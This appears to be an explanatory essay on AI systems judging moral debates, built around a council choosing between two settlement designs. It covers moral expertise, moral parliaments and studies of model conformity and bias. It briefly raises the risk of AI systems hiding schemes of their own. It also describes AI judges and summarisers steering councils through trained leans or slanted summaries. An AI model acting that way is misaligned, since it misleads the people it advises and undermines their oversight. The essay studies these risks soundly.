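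The researchers then had an AI system score the reasoning that models produced before their final answers on 500 of the dilemmas, after checking its marks against those of human experts. On average, the 14 models satisfied 81.1% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 47.9% of those about logical process, which includes making reasonable trade-offs between conflicting moral considerations. (The text of the paper gives slightly lower averages, 77.5% and 41.5%.) The best model satisfied 65.1% of the criteria for logical process. Weighing moral considerations is the skill a debate judge needs most, since A and B will identify most of the considerations for it.

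The results also suggest that a more intelligent system is not necessarily a better moral judge. Scores on *MoReBench* had almost no correlation with scores on popular tests of mathematics, coding and general reasoning. In several model families a smaller model did better than the largest one, but this may be partly because smaller models tend to write out more of their reasoning, which gives the marker more to reward. When the researchers corrected for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. All of the models date from 2025, and newer ones may reason better.

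*MoReBench* avoids rewarding the conclusions its authors like. To check this, the researchers had experts write high-quality reasoning for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This makes the test fair to both A and B. But if both reasoned well, they would score about the same, and the council would still need someone to choose which design to build.

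In a separate set of 150 examples, the researchers told models to reason within a particular moral theory. Models satisfied about 65% of the criteria when they reasoned as utilitarians or as followers of Kant, but 58.0% when they used Aristotle's virtue ethics and 56.7% when they used a theory that derives morality from agreements between self-interested people. An AI judge with the same weakness might follow A's calculation more easily than a third adviser's argument about what a generous community would do.

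### Questions nobody has seen before

An AI judge might reason well about familiar dilemmas but go wrong on a new one, because its training covers a limited range of problems. A pessimist could fear that even AI systems with good intentions would lead people to false moral conclusions, and might prefer to delay advanced AI until philosophers better understand what makes moral reasoning reliable. Someone who thinks that morality comes down to what each person would want on reflection might see less need for a judge. On that view, people could divide the land, let each group build the settlement it prefers and allow the groups to trade.

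A defender of AI judges can answer the pessimist by comparing AI systems with people. Suppose AI systems become at least as good as the best human philosophers at the moral problems philosophers already discuss. There seems to be no particular reason to expect them to do worse than people on new problems, since people also learned their moral judgement from a limited range of cases, and hardly anyone has practised choosing between settlements like these. The human judges here would also be tired councillors, who are unlikely to match the best philosophers. If an AI system reaches a conclusion that no human philosopher would have reached, that alone doesn't make it wrong.

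Whether this answer works depends partly on what makes a moral conclusion right. If moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, people and AI systems can both be wrong about it, and human conclusions deserve no special trust. But on Irving and Askell's standard, the right conclusion is the one people would reach after careful reflection. An AI system that reached a different one would be wrong by definition, however well it argued. A defender of the AI judge would then have to show that AI systems can predict what people would conclude, and skill at philosophy wouldn't be enough to prove that.

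### Conditions for handing over

Bentham's Bulldog doesn't want to hand most critical decisions to today's AI systems, and sets six conditions that they would have to meet first. The first is alignment, which requires strong evidence that the systems aren't hiding schemes of their own. That evidence could come from consistently good behaviour when they had the chance to misbehave, or from research into their inner workings. Second, the systems must be good at philosophy, care about finding moral truths and sometimes hold views that people don't. Third, they must be willing to revise their values instead of locking them in. Fourth, they must still be coherent, with stable preferences that change only for good reasons. Fifth, they must be intelligent enough for the decisions they will make. Sixth, they must have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company, before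 anyone trusts them with larger ones.

According to the essay, current systems fail the condition of coherence. A judge with that failing could give the same transcript different verdicts on different days. The condition about revising values raises another problem, because a judge that stays open to new arguments may reverse its verdict after the council has started building. The council could treat the verdict as final for this settlement and let B reopen the moral question before the next one.

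Philosophical skill is the hardest of the conditions for a council to check. If a good judge will sometimes hold moral views that people don't, the council can't dismiss a verdict just because it is strange. But a faulty judge would also produce strange verdicts. Surveys of philosophers could help the council tell whether the judge argues competently, though philosophers disagree about population ethics.

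Bentham's Bulldog would also like an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process that lets people take back control, and suggests requiring agreement between AI systems from different developers. Under a reversible handoff, the council could dismiss its AI judge after a series of bad verdicts but couldn't veto individual ones, such as the verdict that favoured A. Before any handoff, Bentham's Bulldog wants a period in which people still make the important decisions, mostly in consultation with AI systems. During that period, an AI system could tell the council which adviser it thought had won and why, and the council would then vote.

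## The case for ending the debate without a verdict

The council can also decline to name a winner. It publishes the whole exchange between A and B, anyone can add a new objection later, and councillors may change their minds more than once. A councillor can vote for the small settlement without thinking B won the argument. She might find A more convincing and still think the large settlement costs too much.

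A declared tie is also a verdict, because the judge has compared the arguments and found them equally good. The council could use that finding to justify tossing a coin. When nobody judges, the council has no such finding. B's arguments may be far better than A's, and each councillor has to work out for herself whether they are.

### What an open debate protects

A judge gives anyone who wants to steer the council a single target. A landowner who hoped to sell more land would only need to befriend a human judge or tamper with an AI one. Without a judge, he would have to win over a majority of councillors, who have different weaknesses. This protection is weaker if all the councillors discuss the debate afterwards with the same AI system.

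Ending the debate without a verdict also helps the side that would have lost to survive. A councillor then has to answer the argument of B's supporters, rather than cite a verdict for A. *The Human-AI Reflective Equilibrium*, an essay on AI and moral disagreement, argues that people make moral progress by considering other people's objections, so if everyone came to agree, no rival positions would be left to keep ours in check. The essay also praises AI debate and describes a scenario in which people take advice from the winner. But in that scenario, many individuals have their own AI assistants and are free to ignore the advice, whereas a verdict in the council's debate would apply to the whole settlement.

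Finally, a later council could reopen the question without having to overturn a ruling. This matters in population ethics, where philosophers may still find better theories than A's or B's.

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, defend something close to this position. They want AI systems to help large groups deliberate by prompting reflection, grouping and summarising opinions, and keeping discussion civil, none of which requires an AI system to reach conclusions for the participants. They argue that people benefit from deliberation because they justify themselves to one another and sometimes change their minds, which a machine can't do for them. But they object to AI systems deciding, and a council that itself judged the debate would answer that objection as well as one that gave no verdict.

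### Mill on keeping questions open

The classic defence of leaving moral questions open to challenge is the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), by the philosopher John Stuart Mill. He argues against silencing any opinion, however false or wicked most people think it is. The opinion may be true, and even if it is false, people who never have to defend the truth against it come to hold the truth as "a dead dogma". Most often, he thinks, two opposed opinions each contain part of the truth. A and B could easily each be partly right, A in saying that a settler at welfare 4 makes the world better, and B in saying that no number of barely tolerable lives could outweigh a flourishing settlement. A verdict for either might lead the council to discard what the other got right.

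Mill considers the objection that governments have to act on their opinions even though those opinions might be wrong. He agrees that they have to act, but he thinks we may treat an opinion as true for the purposes of action only if everyone is free to contradict it. On this view, the council could build the small settlement while A went on explaining why that was a mistake.

Mill thought that free discussion often makes partisans more stubborn but helps the calmer bystander who listens to both sides. So he wouldn't mind if A and B never agreed, as long as the councillors were listening. He might be more troubled that the council had assigned the advisers their sides, because he wanted people to hear arguments from those who believe them. Carro and colleagues found that models argue less persuasively against their own positions, which gives this worry some support. But Mill also says that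 where real opponents are lacking, we should imagine them and give them the strongest arguments we can find, which is roughly what an assigned adviser does.

Mill's argument has a limit here, because a judge who declares B the winner doesn't silence A. One of his examples of a fair hearing is the Catholic Church listening to a devil's advocate before it declares someone a saint, and that hearing ends in a verdict. He also expected people to stop disputing more and more questions as humanity improved, and mostly welcomed this. His case is therefore strongest against a verdict that nobody may reopen. But he also observes that people tend to stop thinking about a question once it no longer seems doubtful, and he blames this habit for half their errors. This counts against verdicts in general, because if the council announced that B had won, councillors might stop reading A's replies even though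 they were free to continue.

### A parliament of moral theories

A council that leaves the moral question open still needs a way to choose a design. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposed a method, which he called a kind of metaphor, for individuals who are unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament in proportion to how likely you think it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote, and you do what they choose without having to decide which theory is correct. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) works out the method in more detail.

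In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% credence to a view on which only human welfare matters, which favours the pie because she would enjoy it most. The remaining 60% is split between views that condemn eating pigs, one of which also condemns eating clams. Newberry and Ord think a parliament of delegates for these views would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

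Suppose the council gives 60% credence to the total view and 40% to the threshold view. If the two original designs are the only options, the delegates vote 60 to 40 for the large settlement, and the result is the same as if A had won.

The parliament becomes more useful if someone proposes a medium settlement of 120,000 people, each with a welfare of 8. The 60 delegates could outvote the others, so they would otherwise have no reason to accept it. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if a lottery would decide, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. The option with the most votes actually wins, but the delegates don't know that. If talks fail, they expect a 60% chance of the large settlement and a 40% chance of the small one.

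| Outcome | Score on the total view | Score on the threshold view |
|---|---|---|
| Large settlement | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| Small settlement | 800,000 | 700,000 |
| Medium settlement | 960,000 | 360,000 |
| Lottery between large and small (average) | 920,000 | 280,000 |

The medium settlement beats the lottery on both views, so if delegates judge a gamble by its average score, all 100 have reason to vote for it. A compromise that built half of each original design would not work, because it would score only 900,000 on the total view, and that view's delegates would prefer the lottery.

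But someone had to choose the figures of 60 and 40. Suppose the council had given 40% credence to the total view and 60% to the threshold view. The lottery would then be worth 420,000 on the threshold view, which is more than the medium settlement offers. The threshold view's delegates would refuse the compromise and use their majority to build the small settlement. Whoever sets the credences can therefore change what the council builds, and so performs much of a judge's role.

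Newberry and Ord take the credences as given, which is reasonable for Kira because she can consult her own beliefs. A council has several people's beliefs to consult. *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification* points out that philosophers have treated one person's moral uncertainty and disagreement between people as separate problems, though they are closely related. Averaging the councillors' credences can hide whether they are unsure or disagree. If three councillors have 90% credence in the total view and two have 15%, the average is 60%, the same as if all five had 60% credence. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, since a councillor who claims to be certain gets more delegates for their view. Still, if every councillor's figure counts equally, no one person sets the credences.

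### Letting AI systems agree among themselves

Another way to do without a judge is to let the advisers talk until they agree. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tested this on posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers gave the 1,000 posts that had most divided commenters to three models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model blamed the poster, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information, and explained its answer. If the models disagreed, they read each other's explanations and answered again, for up to four rounds. The researchers told the models to change their answers if necessary, but not just to reach agreement.

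When two models answered at the same time, they agreed at once on 53% to 66% of the posts, depending on the pair, and never agreed on 9% to 17%. Some models revised their first answers far more often than others. Against GPT-4.1, Gemini changed its answer on 41.2% of the posts, while GPT-4.1 changed its answer on only 0.6%. Claude revised 28.2% of its answers against GPT-4.1, which revised 3.1%. On about 290 posts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini disagreed at first and then agreed, nearly always on GPT-4.1's original answer, because GPT-4.1 changed its answer on only six posts in all. GPT-4.1 was also much more lenient in the first round, siding with the poster about 80% of the time, compared with about half the time for Gemini.

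The pattern changed when the models answered in turn. GPT-4.1, the most stubborn model when everyone answered at once, became highly conformist when it spoke second. When Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed with it so often that nearly 90% of the debates ended in the first round, compared with only about 40% when GPT-4.1 spoke first. Gemini agreed with whichever model had spoken before it about 90% of the time.

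Conformity may not fully explain the agreements. When models answered simultaneously and moved from disagreement to agreement, the values they cited became 30% to 60% more similar, whereas those values changed much less in debates that stayed deadlocked. But a model that changes its answer may simply adopt the other's reasons. If the outcome depends on which model is less likely to change its answer, or which one speaks first, that is still steering.

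Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate only once, and newer models have replaced all three, so the exact rates may be out of date. Unlike A and B, the models also chose their own positions. The experiment still gives the council a reason not to treat a joint recommendation from its advisers as neutral. This is less of a problem if councillors hear both advisers disagree to the end and then decide for themselves.

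### Decisions that can't wait

If the council waits for the debate to end before deciding, and nobody ever ends it, the land stays empty. An open debate then favours whoever benefits from leaving things as they are. A farmer who rents the site cheaply could delay the settlement for years by giving the advisers new arguments.

The council can avoid this by fixing the date of its vote before the debate starts and letting the advisers continue afterwards. Mill would allow this, and a moral parliament can recommend a design on any date. But reopening the question later helps only if the council can still change what it did. It could add homes to the small settlement but could hardly remove 980,000 people from the large one. A council that wants to leave the next generation free to choose therefore has a reason to build the small settlement now. That choice favours B even though the council wished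 not to take sides, and A could fairly complain.

### Undeclared verdicts

A summary of the debate can also imply a verdict that no one declared. Most residents won't read the full exchange, so someone will have to summarise it, and if the summary gives A four paragraphs and B one sentence, readers will have little doubt that A won.

AI systems seem prone to under-representing some participants when they summarise a debate. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) collected 3,000 written opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, and tested how 18 language models summarised them. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and the order of the opinions also biased them. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) reports that models summarising European Parliament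 debates under-represented the people who spoke in the middle. A more structured way of summarising reduced that problem for every model tested, but it also revealed differences in how the summaries represented political parties, which the larger bias had hidden. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of groups of AI agents, used a simple majority vote of the agents as the final moral judgement to avoid the biases of AI summarisers.

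The order of votes can decide the outcome too. Newberry and Ord concede that a moral parliament can prefer one option to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Suppose three theories each have a third of the delegates. One ranks the designs large, medium, small; another medium, small, large; and the third small, large, medium. Two-thirds of the delegates then prefer large to medium, two-thirds medium to small, and two-thirds small to large. If the council votes on two designs and then puts the winner against the remaining one, the design left until last always wins, so a clerk who drew up the agenda could choose the settlement.

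The wording of the question also matters, because if the council asks which design produces more welfare, its promises to current residents may never come up.

The council could reduce some of these problems by publishing the full exchange, letting each adviser write its own summary and running the debate in both orders. Appointing a judge wouldn't remove them either, since a judge also hears the arguments in some order and answers a question someone chose. But a resident who disagrees with a declared verdict knows that someone made a decision and can ask for the reasons. If she reads a slanted summary instead, she may never realise there was anything to challenge.

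### Advisers shaped in training

A judge used in training A and B to argue may have given both the same bias before they met the council. The council can't remove that bias by leaving their debate unjudged.

Training may also affect whether AI systems respond to arguments at all. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which had language models act out a film's jury deliberations, attributes their reluctance to change position to training on human feedback, which developers use to make assistants safe and helpful. Llama-4-Scout, a Meta model with lighter training of this kind, changed its position more readily. But the models differ in many other ways, and GPT-4.1's behaviour in Sachdeva and van Nuenen's experiment suggests that the format of a discussion can matter a great deal. *12 Angry AI Agents* also warns that a panel whose final votes match its first ones may only have appeared to deliberate.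 For advisers assigned a side to defend, however, stubbornness is a less serious problem than a shared bias.

A defender of open debate can reply that a judge would hear the same advisers and might correct their bias, but might also add another. The council can check for the bias without a judge. *The Deliberative Illusion* compares the final answers of a group of agents with the answer that the underlying model gives when asked directly. The council could ask the model behind A and B to choose between the two designs. If it consistently chose the small settlement, councillors would know that a weak speech from A might not be the best case for the large one. They could then ask a different developer's model, or a person who believes in the total view, to argue A's side.

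## How a judge of moral questions could be checked

If the council appoints a person or an AI system as judge, it will want evidence that the judge gets moral questions right. Philosophers disagree about what makes a verdict right, and what would count as evidence depends on the answer.

### What would make a verdict right

Moral realists believe in moral truths that are "independent of human practices and thinking", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* puts it. If they are correct and the small settlement is better, a verdict for B is right even if every councillor rejects it after years of thought. Realism is therefore a reason to choose the judge who is best at discovering moral truths. In *Sarah McGrath*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, the philosopher Sarah McGrath said that if objective moral truths exist, people who study ethics or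 think about it more would seem better placed to answer moral questions. An AI system that had thought about ethics longer and better than anyone else would then have a strong claim to judge.

Realism also gives the council a reason to distrust human judges. Dale and Saad (2024) give an example in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Suppose you learn that someone once gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. Your belief might still be true by luck, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection is like the pill because it shaped our values without tracking moral truth. But if this undermines the councillors' values, it also undermines those of an AI judge that learned its values from people. Dale and Saad add that philosophers fiercely dispute these arguments.

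On another account, close to Irving and Askell's standard, the right verdict is the one the deliberator would endorse after ideal reflection. An AI judge that declares A the winner is then predicting that these councillors would accept A's view on reflection, and it can be wrong about them. Suppose it has learned from the considered judgements of thousands of people, most of whom came to accept the repugnant conclusion. It may predict the same of a councillor who would reject that conclusion however long she thought, and its verdict would then be wrong for her.

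When the councillor says what she would conclude on reflection, she is also making a forecast, and she may be worse at it than the AI system. On this account, the best judge is whoever predicts her conclusions most accurately, and that isn't always a human. But she can also do some of the reflecting, which provides evidence of what she would conclude that nobody can produce without her. So the council has a reason to keep deliberating even if it consults an AI judge.

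Other people deny that there is any moral standard beyond the attitudes people have now. McGrath compares moral deference on this view to coming to like a food you disliked because someone else told you it was good. An AI system could still tell a councillor that she has misread the water forecasts or contradicted herself. If she corrects those mistakes and still prefers the small settlement, a judge has nothing left to correct. If her colleagues prefer the large one, a verdict for A only takes their side, so this view supports a vote without a declared winner. Someone can reject independent moral facts without going this far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* notes that an expressivist, who thinks moral claims express attitudes, may still call some moral beliefs justified and even true.

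The council can't determine which account is correct from the fact that supporters of A and B still disagree. Enoch (2008), in *How is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, examined several arguments against moral realism that are based on moral disagreement. He concluded that some clearly fail and that the others raise a challenge realists may be able to meet.

### The credentials problem

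Even if some people or AI systems are moral experts, the council has to recognise one. The philosopher Michael Cholbi called this the credentials problem in *Moral Expertise and the Credentials Problem* (2007). Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, sets out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral expert gives correct moral advice very reliably, though not infallibly.
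2. To recognise an expert, you have to be able to tell whether their advice is correct or their reasons are good.
3. Only someone with moral expertise can tell this.
4. So people without moral expertise can't recognise an expert, and people with it don't need one.

Cholbi concludes that nobody who needs a moral expert can find one, although he grants that experts may exist and may recognise one another.

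Novices can recognise experts in some other fields, because they can see whether a car starts or who won a chess game. Nguyen points out that people can sometimes check a field indirectly too. Few of us can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see whether a reactor works. Cholbi's argument therefore also has to assume that no field with visible results depends on moral knowledge. Nguyen finds this plausible, and uses the term "cognitive island" for a subject that novices can't check directly or indirectly. Judging by the *MoReBench* results, an AI judge's skill at mathematics wouldn't show that it was good at ethics either.

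McGrath raises a similar problem with a different argument in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), which Sherman examines closely in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages* (2014). She begins with a situation that the philosopher Henry Sidgwick described, in which someone contradicts your belief and you have no more reason to suspect an error in their mind than in your own. McGrath argues that we are in this situation with hotly contested moral questions, so our beliefs about them don't amount to knowledge. The public also argues about global warming, but there we can identify the experts and see that they largely agree. We can't do the same for moral questions, because every method of telling who gets them right is itself controversial, and philosophers who have studied the questions thoroughly still disagree. As she put it in a later paper that Nguyen quotes, "we possess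 no analogue to an eye exam" for moral vision.

Cholbi asks how one person could find an expert, whereas McGrath wants a test that people who disagree could all accept. The council needs McGrath's kind of test because five councillors have to share one judge. Those who hold the total view would treat a ruling for A as a sign that the judge is wise, and the others would treat it as a defect in the judge. Nguyen thinks this problem can't be solved on a cognitive island.

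Asking philosophers to vouch for the judge, as Bentham's Bulldog suggests, might only shift the dispute to what counts as moral expertise. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise but disagree about what it consists of. Cholbi (2018), in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, argues that it consists partly of knowing the correct moral theory. If so, the council might have to choose between A's theory and B's before it could identify a judge qualified to make that choice.

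### Recognising someone better than yourself

Nguyen replies to Cholbi that hardly anyone is a complete moral novice. He imagines an academic supervisor who keeps challenging your considered views with new arguments. You usually come to see that they are better than yours, and your old views start to look naive. Using your own judgement throughout, you have found good reason to think your supervisor's is better. Councillors could come to trust an AI judge in the same way, over many debates in which its explanations improved on theirs.

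In another of Nguyen's cases, a man who knows he misjudges what is racially offensive asks his friend Jed about a Halloween costume. He trusts Jed's answer because Jed has good judgement on the moral matters they both understand. This assumes that skill in one part of morality carries over to another. That seems reasonable for a friend, but it is riskier for an AI system, which might judge questions about promises and lies well but go wrong about how many people there should be.

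The council can also ask the judge for less than complete moral expertise. Jones and Schroeter (2016) argue in *Moral Expertise* that the objections to moral expertise look stronger than they are because they focus on overall judgements about what is right. Councillors can tell whether the judge noticed that B never answered A's point about the settler at welfare 4, even if they can't tell whether the small settlement is better.

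They may also be able to rule out bad judges without being able to certify a good one. McGrath now accepts an example of this from the philosopher Nathan King. Opponents of slavery had no independent test of moral judgement, but they had good reason to think that money from the slave trade was distorting the judgement of slavery's defenders. In *McGrath on Moral Knowledge*, King (2011) argues that her key premise is poorly supported and probably false. McGrath challenges her critics to name a current controversy in which one side clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or obvious bias. Sherman tentatively offers same-sex marriage and equality between men and women. Population ethics would be hard to add to his list, since few people stand to make money from the total view, but the council could at least reject a judge whose developer owned the land.

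All these replies depend on the councillors' own moral judgement being roughly sound. If it isn't, Nguyen warns, they will choose experts who share their errors, find the experts' explanations illuminating and become more confident. He calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or malice. A council that already favoured the threshold view could pick its judge this way in good faith, and so could a developer who chose an AI judge because its verdicts seemed wise.

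### Checks without an answer key

Researchers can catch some bad judges without knowing any right answers. For example, they can run the same debate twice, switching which adviser speaks first. If the verdict changes, something other than the merits of the arguments changed it. This test also gives a minimum error rate. Suppose a judge hears 100 debates in both orders and picks different winners in 30 of them. If one side deserved to win each debate, the judge was wrong once in each of those 30, so at least 30 of its 200 verdicts, or 15%, were wrong. The judge may also have been wrong both times in some of the other 70 debates.

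A judge that always chose the smaller population, whatever the advisers argued, would pass this test perfectly. A judge with monstrous values might pass too, since Sherman agrees that defenders of slavery could have made most of their positions logically consistent. Researchers could also reword the case and see whether the verdict changes, but someone has to decide which wordings mean the same thing. If researchers describe building the small settlement as preventing 980,000 lives, A might call the new wording equivalent while B calls it slanted.

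Moral questions that people now consider settled, such as whether one person may own another, are the nearest thing to an answer key. Researchers could give the wrong side the more skilful adviser and see whether the judge still chose correctly. But Cholbi points out that nearly everyone knows there is a presumption against deceiving or injuring people, so easy questions don't reveal who is an expert. A judge that had merely absorbed prevailing opinion would pass, just as it would have passed a slaveholding society's test by defending slavery. For a harder test, researchers could train a model only on text from before abolition and see whether it sided with the abolitionists after hearing both cases.

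The council can also change a fact that nearly everyone considers relevant and see whether the verdict changes. If each life in the large settlement had a welfare of 30 instead of 1, that settlement would be better on both A's view and B's, so a judge that still preferred the small one would need a good explanation. Researchers could also raise the welfare gradually and note when the verdict changes. A judge that adds up welfare should switch to the large settlement at 0.8, and one that uses B's threshold of 5 should switch at 5.7. The council would learn which standard the judge was applying even if the judge never stated it.

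That wouldn't tell the council whether the standard was correct. A judge with its threshold in the wrong place would still respond in the right direction to every change. Another judge might mention everything the councillors care about, including promises to current residents, and then give the promises almost no weight. Nguyen describes a friend who points out details in a painting that you had missed but can then see are important. Councillors could reasonably admire a judge for noticing reasons in the same way, but it may still weigh them badly.

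Finally, the councillors can ask themselves a year later whether they still endorse the verdict. If the right verdict is the one they would endorse after ideal reflection, this comes closest to checking correctness directly. But a persuasive judge with mistaken views could pass, because it would have helped form the opinions the councillors now use to assess it. Asking the residents wouldn't solve this, since the verdict determines who the residents are. 20,000 flourishing people would probably say the council chose well after a verdict for B, but a million people with lives just worth living might say the same after a verdict for A, because most of them would otherwise not exist.

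A sealed prediction would be a better test. Before the councillors hear the verdict, the judge would write down where it expects each of them to stand after six months of reading and discussion. The councillors would then read and discuss without seeing the prediction or getting help from the judge. If few of them changed their minds, a judge could score well by predicting that nobody would, so researchers should look mainly at whether it predicted the changes that did happen.

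### Whether reflection leads to the same place

A judge that carefully applied either the total view or the threshold view might pass most of these checks. If correctness depends on ideal reflection, the council would have to know what its members would conclude after such reflection, and they may reach different conclusions.

*Science Informed Normativity* describes a range of possible outcomes when people rethink their values. At one extreme, people with very similar values end up far apart because the result depends on small details of where they started or how they went about it. At the other, people with very different values end up close together, perhaps because their values concern different aspects of the same thing.

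If reflection from different reasonable starting points usually leads to much the same conclusions, developers might not have to give an AI judge the correct values. They could teach it to reflect well, make it care about doing so, and start it from things people already value. One such judge could then serve every council. But nobody knows how to be confident that a system would keep reflecting well as it became far more capable than people, and a failure might be severe.

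An AI system also might not reach the moral conclusions that people converge on, since people might agree only because they share a psychology. Dale and Saad discuss the philosopher Sharon Street, who thinks that moral facts depend on our attitudes and that a different evolutionary history would therefore have produced different ones. By the same reasoning, an AI judge would have to start from the councillors' values, not its own, to reach conclusions that were right for them.

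Philosophers' failure to agree is some evidence against convergence, but none of them has reflected under ideal conditions. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* treats how people reason morally as an empirical question that a sufficiently advanced psychology could answer with help from AI. Researchers could recruit supporters of A's view and B's view, give them the same information and several months to think, and measure whether their disagreement narrowed. They could also vary the order of the arguments. If otherwise similar people sided with whichever adviser they heard first, even after months of thought, there might be no single conclusion that a councillor would reach on reflection, and so nothing for a judge to predict.

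Suppose instead that three councillors would settle on the total view and two on the threshold view. If ideal reflection determines what is right, a verdict for A is right for three of them and wrong for two, and a better judge wouldn't change that. If realism is true, at least one group is mistaken, but we can't tell which from the split alone. Using one judge everywhere could also hide such splits. If a thousand councils consulted the same system and all got a verdict for A, their agreement might look like a thousand separate confirmations, even though only one system had judged the question.

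A judge that expected the councillors to remain divided could say so instead of naming a winner, and point out that they disagree about whether a life at welfare 4 makes the world better. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to choosing values for AI systems. With the councillors split three to two, the council would have the same 60 to 40 division that made the medium settlement attractive to both sides in the moral parliament.

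## Whether an AI judge brings the steering back

A council that worries that one AI adviser will steer it can ask a second adviser to argue the other side. But if an AI judge then picks the winner, the council is relying on another system whose moral views came from training, and that judge may steer the council instead.

### The argument

In steps, the argument is:

1. People stage a debate because a single adviser's conclusion may reflect its training instead of the merits of the reasons.
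2. On a contested moral question, the arguments don't settle which side won, so the verdict depends partly on the judge's own weights, meaning how much each consideration counts for that judge.
3. An AI judge's weights also come from its training.
4. So whoever shapes the judge can shape the outcome, whatever the advisers say.

Carro and colleagues open their 2026 study of human and AI judges with the trial lawyers' maxim that jury selection wins or loses the case. The choice of an AI judge could likewise steer a moral debate, even if nobody intends it to. A developer who has never heard of population ethics could produce a judge that rejects the repugnant conclusion because most of the people whose writing it was trained on rejected it.

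Few people would deny that training shapes an AI judge, but the claim that arguments don't settle the verdict needs more support. Even after hearing the best arguments from A and B, a judge may have to decide for themselves whether the repugnant conclusion is worse than ignoring a settler at welfare 4.

People seem to give different answers when they judge the same arguments. In the human study for *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), participants chose the better of two arguments about a ban on single-use plastics. Any two participants agreed only 56.0% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. AI systems can also change their answers when they are given no new reasons. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models blamed different people in everyday dilemmas when researchers changed the narrator's point of view, or whether the model explained itself before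 or after its verdict. Most of the changes came in borderline cases, which people are most likely to debate.

A judge seems to have less room to influence the verdict when a question has an answer key. Elasky and colleagues removed the instructions that told their AI judge to be sceptical. On a scale from 0 to 1, its score rose by 0.082 after consultancies but by only 0.014 after debates, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Some individual verdicts could have changed without moving the overall score, but the result still suggests that the relocation argument is much weaker for a question about the settlement's water supply than for one about the value of a life at welfare 1.

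### How far a lean can move a verdict

A simple formula shows how a judge's lean could compete with the arguments:

log-odds(A wins) = w(qA − qB) + b

Here qA and qB are the quality of adviser A's and adviser B's arguments, w is how strongly the judge responds to quality, and b is the judge's lean, which favours A when positive. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means a 50% chance and 0.85 means about a 70% chance.

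If the arguments are equally good and b is 0.85, A wins 70% of the time. If B argues one unit better and w is 0.5, a judge without a lean would choose A 38% of the time, but this judge chooses A 59% of the time. B would have to argue 1.7 units better to have an even chance.

The conclusion that the judge's maker can shape the outcome "whatever the advisers say" is therefore too strong. A judge with the same lean but a w of 2 would choose A only 24% of the time when B argued one unit better. But if A and B run on the same model, they will probably argue about equally well, so even a small lean could decide many of their debates.

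A judge can also favour one side when b is zero. Suppose A's speech is one unit better at precise calculation and B's is one unit better at describing what life would be like for each settler. If the judge gives calculation a weight of 1.2 and description a weight of 0.35, A scores 0.85 higher and again wins 70% of the time. The developer could truthfully say that the judge had no preference between the two views and only rewarded good arguments.

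The number of councils that use the judge matters too. If 1,000 councils hold debates in which both sides argue equally well, and this AI judge decides them all, A wins about 700. Suppose each council appoints a person instead, and half of these people lean towards A by 0.85 while the other half lean towards B by the same amount. A then wins about 500. Each council still has a biased judge, but no single bias shapes every settlement.

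Consulting the AI judge repeatedly makes this worse. If a council asks it for five separate verdicts on an evenly matched debate and follows the majority, A's chance of winning rises from 70% to 84%, because the majority vote reduces random variation but keeps the lean. Five councillors whose leans cancelled out would give A an even chance.

People's leans don't always cancel out. If nearly everyone recoils from the repugnant conclusion, a thousand human judges will favour B too. But an AI judge could exaggerate even a lean it had learned accurately from people. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, describes tests based on the Moral Machine, a worldwide study of how people think self-driving cars should act in moral dilemmas. The larger language models closely matched people's overall preferences, but they answered almost deterministically even where people's preferences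 were a matter of degree. If 60% of people would side with B, a judge like this might side with B nearly every time.

However, one AI judge may not have the same lean everywhere. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that a model's moral decisions changed with the language of the dilemma, and that these changes were only sparsely and inconsistently linked to the values of each language's speakers. Two councils could get different verdicts from the same judge because one debated in Spanish and the other in Hindi, and neither verdict would necessarily fit local opinion.

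### Changing the debaters and changing the judge

Researchers can test the relocation argument by changing the debaters and the judge one at a time. Radharapu, Revel and colleagues did this in *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025), using contested questions from ten datasets, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and political controversies. In one dilemma, a virus threatens to paralyse four patients. Bone marrow from another patient could save them, but the procedure would paralyse the donor.

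Two copies of a model debated each question for three rounds. A judge then read the arguments in both orders and could declare a winner or a tie. The same five models served as debaters and judges. The table shows how each judge's share of ties varied with the model debating.

| Judge | Lowest share of ties | Highest share of ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20% | 27% |
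| Mistral 7B | 32% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 65% |

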